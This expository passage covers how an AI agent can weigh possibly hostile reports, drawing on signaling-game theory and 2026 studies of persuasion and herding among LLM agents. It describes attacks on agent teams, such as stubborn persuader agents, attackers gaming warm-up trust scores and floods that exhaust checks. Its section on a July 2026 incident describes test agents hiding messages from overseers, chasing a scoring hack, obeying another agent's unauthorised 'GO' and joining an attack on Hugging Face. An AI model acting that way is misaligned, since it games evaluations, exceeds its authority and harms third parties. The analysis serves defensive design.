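Demanding near certainty helps the agent only if the sender can meet the demand. *Screening for Choice Sets* (2026) includes a case in which even the most informative available test leaves the receiver below its minimum standard, so no test can win approval. The honest scanner's alarms are correct only 67% of the time. An agent that acts on them is right 94.5% of the time overall, while one that insists on 80% ignores them all and is right 90% of the time. At a threshold of 80%, a takeover risk above 2.8% also rules out every alarm.

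The sender must also know the threshold and respond to it. A scanner with fixed settings will not improve when one customer becomes stricter. Better evidence also costs money. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models an informer that pays for research to persuade an evaluator, as a company does when it seeks approval for a drug. The paper finds that if research is costly enough, giving the informer authority over the process is best for the two sides combined.

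The hardest condition to meet is that the agent must do what it announced. If an alarm raises the probability to 60%, acting is better than not acting, whatever the agent announced. A vendor that expects the agent to give in will go back to raising false alarms for one clean package in nine. A language model that decides each case afresh is poorly suited to keeping this commitment, because the vendor can argue for an exception in the same message as the alarm. A developer could put the rule in ordinary code that the model cannot override and let the vendor see that code.

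The agent would lose little by carrying out a threat to ignore the vendor. Lin and colleagues describe a receiver that works out what each side would gain from the sender's policy and ignores the sender if its own share falls below a "satisfaction threshold". When the vendor aims for exactly 50%, the agent loses nothing by ignoring it. If reading alarms takes any time or money, the agent is better off not reading them, and *Keeping the Listener Engaged* (2020) points out that persuasion would then fail completely. The vendor therefore has to offer the agent some benefit to keep its attention. If the vendor aims for 55%, the agent is right about 91.8% of the time, and ignoring the vendor would lower that by 1.8 percentage points.

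### Using a lie detector

A lie sometimes leaves traces, such as a log file with impossible timestamps. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) adds an imperfect lie detector to a cheap-talk game. The sender is a saboteur that wants the receiver to be wrong in either direction. In the running example, it wants the agent to take clean services offline and leave compromised ones running. The detector flags a share β of lies and a smaller share α of true statements.

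The boundaries they derive give a simple rule. Let *L* be the smaller of β/α, which measures how strongly a flag points to a lie, and (1 − α)/(1 − β), which measures how strongly the absence of a flag points to the truth. The agent should use the message and the detector only if its prior odds are within a factor *L* of its break-even odds. Otherwise it should ignore both, leaving the service running if its prior odds are below that range and taking it offline if they are above. The table gives the range of priors in which the detector is worth following.

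| Detector | *L* | Both errors equally bad | False rejection four times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 60% of lies, 30% of truths | 1.75 | 36% to 64% | 12.5% to 30% |
| Flags 90% of lies, 30% of truths | 3 | 25% to 75% | 8% to 43% |
| Flags 90% of lies, 5% of truths | 9.5 | 9.5% to 90.5% | 2.6% to 70% |

With a prior of 10%, the weakest detector is useless at either cost ratio, and the middle one helps only if false rejections are worse. The best one barely helps when the errors are equally bad, since the agent would be right 90.5% of the time, compared with 90% if it ignored every report.

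Within the range, if the agent believes every unflagged message and treats every flagged one as a lie, a saboteur can exploit it by telling the truth. If the detector flags 90% of lies and 30% of truths, the agent will disbelieve 30% of true messages and be right only 70% of the time. In Pawlick and colleagues' equilibrium, the agent chooses at random whether to believe a flagged message. With this detector, it believes a flagged message one time in six, which makes it right 75% of the time whether the saboteur lies or tells the truth.

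Their numerical results suggest that, for a given difference between β and α, the receiver does best when the detector misses lies as often as it flags truths. A detector that flags 80% of lies and 20% of truths would make the agent right 80% of the time, compared with 75% for the 90%/30% detector. The share of honest messages is a poor measure of how well a detector works. With equal costs, and within the range where the agent follows the detector, the saboteur tells the truth 75% of the time against the 90%/30% detector but only about 10% of the time against a 90%/5% one. The agent is still right more often with the 90%/5% detector because it catches most of the lies.

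The case is simpler when the attacker always wants the outage. The attacker reports tampering every time, so the agent learns only from whether the detector flags the report.

### Claims that a sender can prove

A sender can't lie about anything it has to prove, but it can keep quiet. Economists call this *verifiable disclosure*, and *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes it as the other main approach to communication besides cheap talk. The classic result is that keeping quiet does not help. Suppose a source can prove how many of ten checks a package failed, with every number from 0 to 10 equally likely, and wants the agent to think the number is high. If every source stayed silent, the agent would assume 5, so sources with 6 or more would speak up. The agent would then assume an average of 2.5 for those still silent, so sources with 3 or more would speak up too. This continues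 until only a source with no failed checks has nothing to gain by speaking. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) gives the same argument, known as *unravelling*, for a seller who knows the quality of a product.

An agent can encourage senders to provide evidence by treating missing evidence as unfavourable. If a scanner says that a package contains malicious code but does not identify the lines, the agent should trust the report less. A report without proof would be worthless if every honest source could supply it, but the code may be confidential or there may have been no time to collect proof. Suppose proof is missing from 20% of true reports and all false ones. Its absence then divides the odds of tampering by five, so a report that would otherwise have made tampering 67% likely makes it only 29% likely.

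Commitment is less important for the receiver when senders have hard evidence. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (2022) describes work by Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein on a receiver that accepts or rejects a claim after seeing evidence. They found that the best rule the receiver could commit to is one it would be willing to follow without commitment. This result covers evidence the sender already has, but a vendor that designs its own scanner can still choose what evidence will exist.

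*Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2024) studies a sender that investigates in private and can then prove some of what it finds. If the sender can prove something more favourable to its case than the receiver's prior, the receiver treats vague claims with maximum scepticism and ends up learning everything the sender knows. The sender therefore limits what it investigates. For example, it might stop examining a package as soon as the signs of tampering are just strong enough to get the outage.

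Escudé finds that the receiver does best when the sender can prove a finding only if it is certain. A partial result is then useless to the sender, so it investigates fully and reveals what it finds. This arrangement has the same weakness as a threshold near 100%, because an honest scanner that can never be certain would have nothing credible to report.

### A tournament between language models

*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) tested how LLM agents behave when a receiver can check some claims but not others. In each episode, a sender knows 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, and half of them are checkable. The sender pays for each claim it makes and can leave facts out. The receiver reads the message, pays to check a few claims and estimates every fact. The sender wants accurate estimates of some facts and flattering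 estimates of others. If a perfectly reliable check contradicts any of the sender's claims, the sender loses its whole reward for persuasion.

Five models played both roles against one another in 30 versions of the game, with 90 episodes for each pairing. The table gives average payoffs across the two game sizes, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Model | As sender | As receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1-Fast-Reasoning | 0.52 | 0.49 |
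| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.46 | −0.09 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 0.45 | 0.55 |

Mahmud and colleagues conclude that the better a model is as a sender, the worse it tends to be as a receiver. Five models are few for such a conclusion, and GPT-4.1-mini did poorly in both roles. As a receiver, it made estimates nearly as accurate as the other models', but it spent far more on checking. GPT-5-mini had the highest average payoff as a receiver even though it was the most likely to disbelieve true claims, which made up 22% of all facts when weighted by importance.

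The senders left out much more in the larger game. Kimi omitted 54% of the facts, weighted by importance, up from 9% in the smaller game. It also continued to invent checkable facts, which worked well in the smaller game but got it caught more often in the larger one. Grok invented about as much and was caught far less. GPT-4.1-mini told no lies and still earned 0.46 as a sender, not far below the best score of 0.52.

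To test the effect of the rules, Mahmud and colleagues replayed the game with Grok as sender and GPT-5-mini as receiver. When they removed the checks and made claims free, Grok invented and exaggerated much more. When they showed the receiver the true value of every fact Grok mentioned, Grok largely stopped inventing facts and left out unfavourable ones. GPT-5-mini's estimates were most accurate under these disclosure rules and least accurate when it could check nothing. It also trusted true claims less as checking became harder, so weak verification led to false rejections as well as successful lies.

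These shifts match the theory, though they come from a single pair of models. The senders were told to maximise their payoff through persuasion, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how often they would mislead unprompted. The rules also excluded messages that try to hijack the receiver with hidden instructions.

The receivers could have done better. Mahmud and colleagues gave Grok a summary of how often the tournament's most successful receivers had checked each kind of claim and how much they had spent. Grok's average payoff as a receiver then rose by 0.8% in the smaller game and 6.5% in the larger one, mainly because it spent less on checks.

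The move from invention to omission suggests a risk in penalising only false statements. *Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) compares penalties for departing from the literal truth with penalties for leaving the receiver with a false belief. In its model, ordinary language describes the facts imperfectly. A higher penalty for literal untruth reduces exaggeration, but it also makes reports less informative, because senders stick to the standard wording even where it fits badly. A higher penalty for deception makes reports more informative but increases exaggeration, though a receiver that expects the exaggeration can correct for it. The most efficient way to get nearly full information in the model is to penalise deception heavily and tolerate some literal untruth. A developer who scores sources could therefore record whether each report would have led the agent to the right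 decision, as well as whether its sentences were true.

### Secret and random thresholds

An agent might try to hide its threshold so that senders can't aim for it. Suppose the vendor from the persuasion example does not know whether the agent's threshold is 50% or 80%. If the vendor aims for 80%, it gets the outage 12.5% of the time either way. If it aims for 50%, it gets the outage 20% of the time when the threshold is 50% and never when it is 80%. The vendor will therefore aim for 80% if it thinks the chance of the higher threshold is above 37.5%. An agent whose real threshold is 50% then gets the full benefit of the stricter one without having to turn down any report it would like to accept.

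A threshold is hard to keep secret because the sender learns something about it each time the agent accepts or rejects a report. If the sender can choose how strong each report is, six reports are enough to narrow a threshold between 50% and 100% to a range of less than one percentage point. When many agents run the same software, an attacker can practise on its own copy without alerting anyone.

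A random threshold can work even if the sender knows exactly how the agent chooses it. Suppose the agent picks a new threshold for each claim, with every value from 50% to 100% equally likely. It will then accept a report that raises the probability of tampering to μ with probability 2μ − 1. With a prior of 10%, a sender that always aims for μ gets the outage at this rate:

(0.1/μ) × (2μ − 1) = 0.1 × (2 − 1/μ)

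The rate is 0 if the sender aims for 50%, 7.5% if it aims for 80%, and 10% if it aims for 100%. The sender does best by being completely accurate, even though it wants the outage every time.

A random threshold also lets the agent accept some reports from honest sources that cannot reach a high fixed threshold. The agent would accept a third of the honest scanner's alarms, which reach 67%, and would be right 91.5% of the time, compared with 90% under a fixed threshold of 80% and 94.5% if it accepted them all. Like a strict fixed threshold, a random one requires the agent to reject some reports that it would be right to accept, so it needs the same kind of binding commitment.

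The agent must also keep the same threshold when a sender repeats a claim. If it picked a new threshold for every message, a sender whose reports reach only 60% would have a 20% chance of success each time and about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. An attacker with several identities could make the repeats look like separate reports, so the agent has to attach the threshold to the claim instead of the sender.

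Private evidence, such as the agent's own logs, also makes it harder for a sender to know how much support a report needs. Arieli and colleagues find that under Bayesian persuasion, such evidence can only hurt the sender, though the harm is negligible if the evidence is very weak. Under cheap talk, it can help the sender. In their example, the expert's average payoff can rise from 3 to about 3.17 if the policymaker privately receives a signal that is right 60% of the time. Private evidence still gives the agent information that the sender did not write, which secrecy and randomness cannot provide when the agent's only evidence is an attacker's unsupported word.

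## Reports from several agents at once

If the maintaining agent does not trust any single source enough to act, it can wait until several agree. It might ask five scanners about the package and take the service offline only if at least three report tampering. The trust threshold is then K, the minimum number of the N sources that must agree before the agent acts. How well this protects the agent depends on how many of the sources an attacker controls and whether the others reached their conclusions separately.

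### Counting the sources that agree

Suppose four of the five sources are honest scanners whose mistakes are unrelated. Each catches 90% of real problems and raises a false alarm for 5% of clean packages. The fifth source belongs to an attacker who always lies, so it reports tampering when the package is clean and reports nothing when it is malicious.

With K = 3 and a clean package, the attacker raises one alarm, so the agent makes a false acceptance if at least two of the four honest scanners also raise one. The chance of exactly two is 6 × 0.05² × 0.95², or about 1.35%, and three or four add about 0.05%. With a malicious package, the attacker stays silent, so at least three of the four honest scanners must detect the problem, which happens 94.8% of the time. The table lists the results for every K, with errors counted over 1,000 packages, 100 of them malicious.

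| Alarms required (K) | False claims accepted | True claims accepted | Errors per 1,000 packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.99% | 900 |
| 2 | 18.5% | 99.6% | 167 |
| 3 | 1.4% | 94.8% | 18 |
| 4 | 0.05% | 65.6% | 35 |
| 5 | Almost none | 0% | 100 |

If both kinds of error are equally bad, K = 3 is best. It leads to 18 errors, compared with 55 for an agent that acts on one honest scanner's alarms, so the extra sources help even though one of them always lies. K = 2 is better only if a false rejection is more than about 32 times as bad as a false acceptance. K = 4 is better if a false acceptance is more than about 2.4 times as bad as a false rejection.

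A second liar among the five makes the rule worse than ignoring every report. With K = 3, the agent now accepts 14.3% of false claims and only 72.9% of true ones, so it makes about 155 errors per 1,000 packages, compared with 100 if it ignored every report. Changing K does not help. At K = 2 the two liars can cause an outage by themselves, and at K = 4 they can prevent a justified one. In general, K has to be larger than the number of liars but no larger than the number of honest sources, which is possible only if honest sources outnumber liars.

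An attacker who only wants to cause the outage will raise the alarm every time, as in the earlier examples, and is easier to withstand. With one such attacker among the five agents, a threshold of K = 4 accepts 0.05% of false claims and 94.8% of true ones.

*Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (Kailkhura, Han and colleagues, 2013) studies the same problem for sensors that each send a single yes or no to a central receiver. In computing, a "Byzantine" component is one that may behave in any way, including lying. The receiver knows what share of the sensors an attacker controls but not which ones. The paper proves that an attacker who controls half of them can make the reports worthless, so that the receiver can do no better than follow its prior.

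In the running example, suppose each of the attacker's scanners examines the package and reports the opposite of what it finds. If half the scanners do this, one picked at random raises the alarm for 50% of malicious packages (the average of 90% and 10%) and also for 50% of clean ones (the average of 5% and 95%). An alarm then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the agent would learn nothing even from a thousand such scanners. An attacker who already knows whether the package is malicious needs to control only about 46% of the scanners to have the same effect. By the same formula, an attacker whose scanners only add alarms would have to control every scanner to make the reports completely worthless.

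Kailkhura and colleagues also worked out how an attacker who does not know K can make its reports wrong as often as possible. When 10% of packages are malicious, its scanners should report malicious packages as safe and safe ones as malicious. When only 1% are malicious, they should report every package as malicious. Most alarms based on the scanners' actual results would then be false, so suppressing those alarms would help the receiver.

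### Sources that share their mistakes

These calculations assume that honest sources make unrelated mistakes. Scanners that run on the same language model may overlook the same malicious code, and a file that fools one will probably fool the others. Scanners built on different models may still rely on the same database of known threats, or one may repeat another's report.

A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent sources that *n* correlated ones are worth:

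effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here *r* is the correlation between the errors of any two sources. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same ones. When *r* = 0.5, ten sources are worth about 1.8 independent sources (10/5.5). A hundred are worth 1.98, and adding more can never raise the total above 1/*r*, which is 2.

The formula is exact for an average of numerical estimates but only a guide for alarms, though a small example gives a similar result. Suppose all five scanners are honest. Half the time they judge the package separately, and the other half they all repeat one scanner's finding, which makes *r* exactly 0.5.

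| Rule | False claims accepted, separate | False claims accepted, r = 0.5 | True claims accepted, separate | True claims accepted, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 2.6% | 99.1% | 94.6% |
| 5 of 5 | Almost none | 2.5% | 59.0% | 74.5% |

Raising K from 3 to 5 hardly reduces false acceptances when the scanners copy one another, because they all report the same copied mistake. Five alarms from independent scanners would have a likelihood ratio of nearly 1.9 million. With copying, the ratio is about 30, not much more than the 18 for a single alarm. If an ordinary package has a 1% prior probability of tampering, one alarm raises it to 15%, and five alarms from scanners that copy one another raise it to only 23%.

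An agent can estimate *r* from past reports if it records which sources were wrong together. Two independent scanners would both raise a false alarm for about 0.25% of clean packages, while two with *r* = 0.5 would do so for about 2.6%. Without such a record, a cautious agent can treat all sources that share a model, a threat database or an owner as one source. This also protects against an attacker's fake identities if the agent can tell that they belong together.

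### When agents see one another's answers

Even sources that start with separate evidence can lose their independence by reading one another's conclusions. Economists described the mechanism in 1992 and called it an *information cascade*.

Suppose the five honest scanners announce in turn whether the service should go offline. Each knows what the earlier ones announced, both errors are equally bad, and the prior is 10%. If the first scanner finds nothing, it says no. Even if the second finds clear signs of tampering, the probability that the package is malicious is only 17% given the first scanner's answer, so the second also says no. It would have said no whatever it found, so the third learns nothing from its answer and is in the same position, as are the fourth and fifth. The group therefore misses every malicious package that the first scanner missed, or 10% of them. It would have missed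 0.9% under the 3-of-5 rule with separate reports.

Every scanner in this example reasons correctly, so improving their reasoning would not help. They fail because each reports its decision without the evidence behind it. If the second scanner had reported what it found, the others could have used that evidence.

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests how strongly language models follow one another. It adapts the 2006 Music Lab experiment, in which people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs and some of them could see how often others had downloaded each one. In the new version, each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend.

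For each of 13 models, 1,440 agents worked without knowing what the others had chosen, and 16 groups of 720 agents saw a running count of recommendations. In half of these groups, the list also put the most recommended songs first. The experiment used 168,480 agents in all.

Seeing the counts moved every model's choices away from those its agents made alone. By the study's measure of divergence, the models moved on average about nine times as far as people had when the list was in random order, and about four times as far when popular songs came first. Models that don't reason before answering diverged 2.4 times as far as those that do when the order was random, and 3.2 times as far when popular songs came first. With popular songs first, GPT-5 was close to the human figure, while the small model Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far.

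The early choices were largely due to chance but had a lasting effect. For all 13 models, when popular songs came first, the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to independent agents did. In 15 of 16 human groups, later choices had matched independent taste better than earlier ones, but the models' groups showed no consistent movement toward or away from it.

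The comparison with people is loose because the people listened to and downloaded songs by real bands, whereas the models read lyrics. There was also no right answer, so following the crowd was not necessarily a mistake. Models that scored higher on a general test of ability herded less, and Hashemi and colleagues expect this trend to continue for simple tasks. They also say that agents may herd more if they talk to one another or have incentives to conform than if they see only a count.

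A second experiment did have right answers. In *POIROT*, Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026) had teams of agents work out which part of their own system had caused a failure. Each agent first wrote an assessment of its own and the others' work. In one condition it then voted privately after reading only its own assessment, and in another it read everyone's assessments before voting.

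The largest effect appeared in a simulated trading firm with 12 agents and 15 components that might be at fault. The researchers planted one fault in each of 102 trials per model.

| Model | Correct group verdicts, votes cast separately | Correct group verdicts, after reading all assessments |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85% | 36% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 83% | 34% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 67% | 54% |

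The cause was a harmless oddity in one data feed, which contained financial results from after the simulated date. Most of the assessments mentioned it. Agents voting separately usually named the component they thought most serious, which was nearly always the real culprit. After reading that their colleagues suspected the analyst who used the odd feed, many added that analyst to their vote. They often still named the real culprit, but the innocent analyst now had at least as many votes.

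Unanimity would have been a misleading sign of accuracy here. DeepSeek's agents were never unanimous when they voted separately. After reading the assessments, they were unanimous in 55% of trials, but their accuracy fell by 49 points. Unanimity also rose in the two other sets of tests, on general tasks and a simulated rehabilitation clinic, although accuracy there changed by at most about 5 points, and never significantly in statistical terms. On the general tasks, 36% of GPT-OSS 120B's individual votes were exactly right after reading, up from 20%, yet the group's verdict hardly improved because the agents were now making the same mistakes. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues cite a 1992 result that predicts this: a majority's advantage over its members shrinks as their votes become correlated.

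Letting the agents question one another before voting did not solve the problem. In the trading firm, it recovered part of the loss for two of the three models, but all three remained 17 to 35 points below separate voting. In the clinic, it lowered accuracy by a further 13 to 16 points. A receiver that wants to count sources should therefore collect each one's report before any of them sees the others'. The receiver can use any later discussion to find new evidence, but it should not count the resulting agreement as extra votes.

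### How one persistent agent can sway a group

Agents that work as a team often have to exchange views over several rounds. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen proposed a simple model of how people's opinions change in such exchanges. In each round, an agent's new belief is:

new belief = γ × starting belief + (1 − γ) × [α × current belief + (1 − α) × weighted average of the others' beliefs]

The number γ measures how attached the agent is to its initial belief, and α measures how reluctant it is to change its current one. Both lie between 0 and 1. The weights in the average describe how much attention the agent gives to each of the other agents.

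Suppose six agents discuss whether the package is malicious. Five are honest and start at 10%. The sixth stays at 100%. For simplicity, α is 0, γ is 0.2 for the honest agents, and each honest agent averages all six beliefs equally, including its own. The first average is 25%, so each honest agent moves to 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 25%, or 22%. The average is now 35%, and they move to 30%. After another round they are at about 35%, and they eventually settle at 46%.

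Nobody has produced any new evidence during this time. Under Bayes' rule, hearing the same unsupported claim again would change nothing, but in this model it counts again in every round. The honest agents also pass it on, because each one's belief now contains part of the attacker's. If they had no attachment to their starting beliefs (γ = 0), they would all end at 100% even if they gave the attacker very little attention, though it would take longer.

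In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) tested whether teams of LLM agents behave like this. The main teams had six agents, including an attacker instructed to defend a randomly chosen wrong answer and rebut the others. The teams discussed 100 common-sense questions and 100 questions about choosing a software tool. In each of ten rounds, every agent stated a probability for each possible answer.

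The equation described the agents' stated beliefs well, although the agents did not use it. When fitted to all ten rounds, it accounted for 85% to 98% of the variation in those beliefs, depending on the model and the questions. When fitted to only the earlier rounds, it accounted for 77% to 97% of the variation in the last three.

The attacker's position in the team made a large difference. In a star-shaped team, all messages pass through one central agent, as when a coordinator directs several workers. The table compares the worked example with the experiments. In the experiments, "success" is the share of honest agents that started with the right answer and ended with a wrong one, counting only questions the team got right without an attacker.

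| Attacker's position | Honest agents' average final belief, worked example | Attack success, experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of a star | 82% | 65% |
| Team in which everyone hears everyone | 46% | 33% |
| Edge of a star | 35% | 24% |

The two columns measure different things, but the order is the same. Many agent systems have a central coordinator, so the coordinator should get more protection than the workers.

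The equation has no term for whether the persistent agent is right. If the sixth agent had compared the files and found malicious code, the other five would still settle at 46%. Any change that makes it harder to mislead the group through persistence alone also makes it harder for a lone honest agent to correct the group.

### Three remedies and what they cost

Abedini and colleagues derive three remedies from the model. The first is to add honest agents. In the worked example where every agent hears all the others, the honest agents settle at about 16% with 60 agents in total, instead of 46%. In the experiments, increasing the team from four agents to eight generally reduced the attacker's success. But every extra agent uses computing time, and if the attacker is at the centre of a star network, the honest agents in the example end at 82% however many there are.

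Extra agents also don't help much if everybody attends to the same few sources. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a different effective number, based on how much each agent's original evidence contributes to the group's final belief. It is 1 divided by the sum of the squared contributions. If one of ten agents contributes half and the other nine share the rest equally, the effective number is only about 3.6. Liu and colleagues proved that when attention is narrow enough and concentrates on one dominant agent, the effective number cannot exceed 8, whatever the size of the group.

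The researchers tested this by controlling which colleagues' messages each agent saw. In one task, 24 agents each held a different clue, and a confident agent with the wrong answer occupied the most influential position. Letting agents see more colleagues' messages raised the group's accuracy by 64 percentage points. In Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify a hidden enemy, the gain for 16 agents was 61 points. When the researchers removed the dominant wrong source, limiting the messages agents saw no longer caused accuracy to collapse.

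Liu and colleagues also tried reducing a source's weight whenever it received more than its share of attention. When attention was narrow, this raised accuracy over several rounds of discussion from 10% to 61% on the clue task, but only from 5% to 18% in the shorter Werewolf game. Most of these agents were copies of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, so newer models may respond differently. Equal influence is best only if the sources are equally accurate. Giving the scanners equal influence would discard some of what the maintaining agent had learned about which ones are reliable.

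The second remedy is to make honest agents more stubborn. A developer can tell them to check colleagues' claims critically, or tie their answers to a verified database. Raising γ from 0.2 to 0.5 in the worked example lowers the final belief from 46% to 23%. If the sixth agent is right and the break-even probability is 33%, that change turns a correct decision into a false rejection. Abedini and colleagues warn that stubborn agents find it harder to agree, and that a stubborn agent who is honest but less competent gains undue influence. Instructions also have limited effect on some models. Ministral-3-14B, the smallest model they tested, remained highly vulnerable whatever character they gave it.

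The third remedy is to give the attacker's messages less weight, which requires identifying the attacker. The researchers had a central owner test the agents on questions with known answers, using only the answers each agent gave before hearing from the others. The owner then attached a trust score to every message and told the agents to follow trusted agents instead of the majority.

One version set the scores after ten warm-up questions and never changed them. Another started every agent at the same score and updated the scores on a random 20% of the real questions. The table shows how often attacks succeeded, including those by an attacker that knew which questions were the warm-up and answered them correctly.

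| Model | No trust scores | Random updates | Warm-up | Warm-up, attacker games it | Warm-up and random updates, attacker games warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 49% | 35% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 5% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 16% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

The warm-up worked for every model when the attacker answered wrongly from the beginning. Fixed scores were much worse than no scores if the attacker first earned its score by answering correctly, because the honest agents then trusted it. Random updates reversed most of this harm, but three of the five models were still easier to mislead than they had been without any scores. The attacker would have gained less from its ten correct answers if each source's influence had been limited.

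The random updates also depend on the owner knowing some right answers. An attacker could lie only where the owner cannot check, a case Abedini and colleagues leave for future work.

### The message board of July 2026

A much larger group of agents influenced one another in July 2026, outside any experiment on influence. OpenAI was testing agents on difficult cybersecurity tasks and meant to keep them apart, but they found a way to leave messages for one another. Many later attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the messages for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They count about 1,200 agents on the message board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents in the attack.

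Much of this activity was based on a false report. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete properly, and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. They believed the scoring would check how each agent had obtained its answer. Some had read this in the published paper about the test and told others, including a newcomer that went on to direct much of the work. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents seem to have carried out the attack mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so they were trying to get past a check that did not exist.

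Counting sources would not have protected a newcomer from this mistake. Hundreds of agents relied on the same assumption, but they got it from the same paper or from one another, so their agreement was little more evidence than one agent's reading of that paper.

The agents also accepted permission from other agents that had no authority to give it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems, recognised that its instructions did not cover this, and stopped. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and went ahead. The message contained no evidence that anyone with authority had approved the action, so the agent's reason for stopping still applied.

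Of 533 agents active on the board when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their tasks, but thought the results would be useful and were inclined to help their "peers". Some agents refused, and a few argued against particular tactics.

The incident cannot show how much of this was due to other agents' messages, because the agents also stood to raise their own scores. The investigators also had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the reading. OpenAI nevertheless concludes that its agents did not consistently distrust goals passed along by other agents, and it is building training exercises that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions. This training would apply directly to the "GO" message, but not necessarily to the mistaken claim about the scoring,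 which was a report rather than an instruction.

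## Checking a report before acting, and limiting the action

So far the maintaining agent has had two options, to act on a report or ignore it. Often it can also check the claim first, for example by comparing its copy of the package with the published original. It then needs two thresholds, so that it ignores reports below the lower one, acts on reports above the upper one, and checks those in between.

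### Where the two thresholds lie

Suppose a check costs k and always gives the right answer. At a probability of p, ignoring the report costs pR on average, as before, and acting on it costs (1 − p)A, where A and R are the costs of a false acceptance and a false rejection. Checking costs k in every case, because the agent then makes the right decision. The agent should therefore check when:

k/R < p < 1 − k/A

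If both errors cost 100 and a check costs 10, the agent should check any report whose probability of being true is between 10% and 90%. If a false rejection costs 400 instead, the lower limit falls to 2.5% and the upper limit stays at 90%. The range disappears when the cost of a check, k, reaches AR/(A + R), where A is the cost of a false acceptance and R is the cost of a false rejection. That limit is 50 in the first case and 80 in the second. Once k reaches it, checking is never worthwhile, and the agent has to use the break-even probability to decide whether to act.

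The table shows how much a check costing 10 saves in the earlier example of 1,000 packages with 20% attackers. The sources send 92 true alarms and 216 false ones, and each error costs 100. The third and fifth rows assume that the agent can also score each report, with a *d′* of 2.

| Rule | False acceptances | False rejections | Checks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on every alarm | 216 | 0 | 0 | 21,600 |
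| Ignore every alarm | 0 | 92 | 0 | 9,200 |
| Best single threshold | 17 | 26 | 0 | 4,300 |
| Check every alarm | 0 | 0 | 308 | 3,080 |
| Ignore, check or act, depending on the score | 1 | 4 | 139 | 1,950 |

Easy checks reduce both false acceptances and false rejections, which moving a single threshold cannot do. They also make it less important to agree on how bad each error is. Suppose a report has a 30% probability of being true. Without a check, somebody who thinks a false rejection is four times as bad as a false acceptance would act on it, and somebody who thinks the two are equally bad would ignore it. If checking counts as a loss of 10, both would check. Checks also make mistakes about the attack rate less important. An agent that believes every source is honest gives an alarm a 67% probability of being true, and one that knows about the attackers gives it 30%, but both would check.

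### Weak, forged and slow checks

Real checks are sometimes wrong. If a check costing 10 gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, whether the report is true or false, the total expected cost of using it is 15, and the range of probabilities in which checking is worthwhile narrows to between 15% and 85%. With a 20% error rate, the range is 30% to 70%. With a 40% error rate, the check is no longer worth using.

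An error rate measured on honest mistakes can be badly misleading if an attacker can forge what the check reads. Suppose the scanner's message links to a web page with a full analysis, and the agent checks the report by reading that page. This might catch every honest mistake, since an honest scanner's page would show that the evidence was weak, but an attacker's page will always confirm the attacker's message. In the example, 180 of the 216 false alarms come from attackers. Those 180 pass the check along with the 92 true alarms, so passing raises the probability of tampering only from 30% to 34%. An agent that acted on every alarm that passed would lose about 21,000, more than twice what it would lose by ignoring them all.

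The agent should ask who controls the evidence that a check depends on. It can download the original package from the registry over its own connection and use a tool it already had to compare the files. Opening a link in a suspicious message is a poor check for the additional reason that the link itself may be the attack.

Checks also take time. Let D be the damage that a real compromise does while the check is running. Checking now costs k + pD, and the range becomes:

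k/(R − D) < p < (A − k)/(A + D)

With A and R at 100 and k at 10, a D of 50 narrows the range in which checking is worthwhile to between 20% and 60%. When D reaches 80, the agent should decide without checking. This gives an attacker who wants to prevent a check a reason to invent a deadline, like the six-minute one attached to the word "GO" in July 2026. The agent should estimate D from what it knows about this kind of fault, since any sender can easily claim urgency.

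The agent may also be able to stop the damage while it checks, perhaps by blocking the service's outgoing connections. If this costs 5 whether or not the report is true, checking costs 15 in all and the range widens again to between 15% and 85%.

An attacker can also use up the agent's capacity to check. Suppose the agent can make 20 checks a day and normally receives 20 reports, half of them true. The attacker adds 180 false reports that look the same. If the agent checks 20 at random, it will check only one of the ten true reports on average. Each unchecked report has a 5% chance of being true, so the agent will ignore them. The attacker has then suppressed about nine true reports without making the agent believe anything false.

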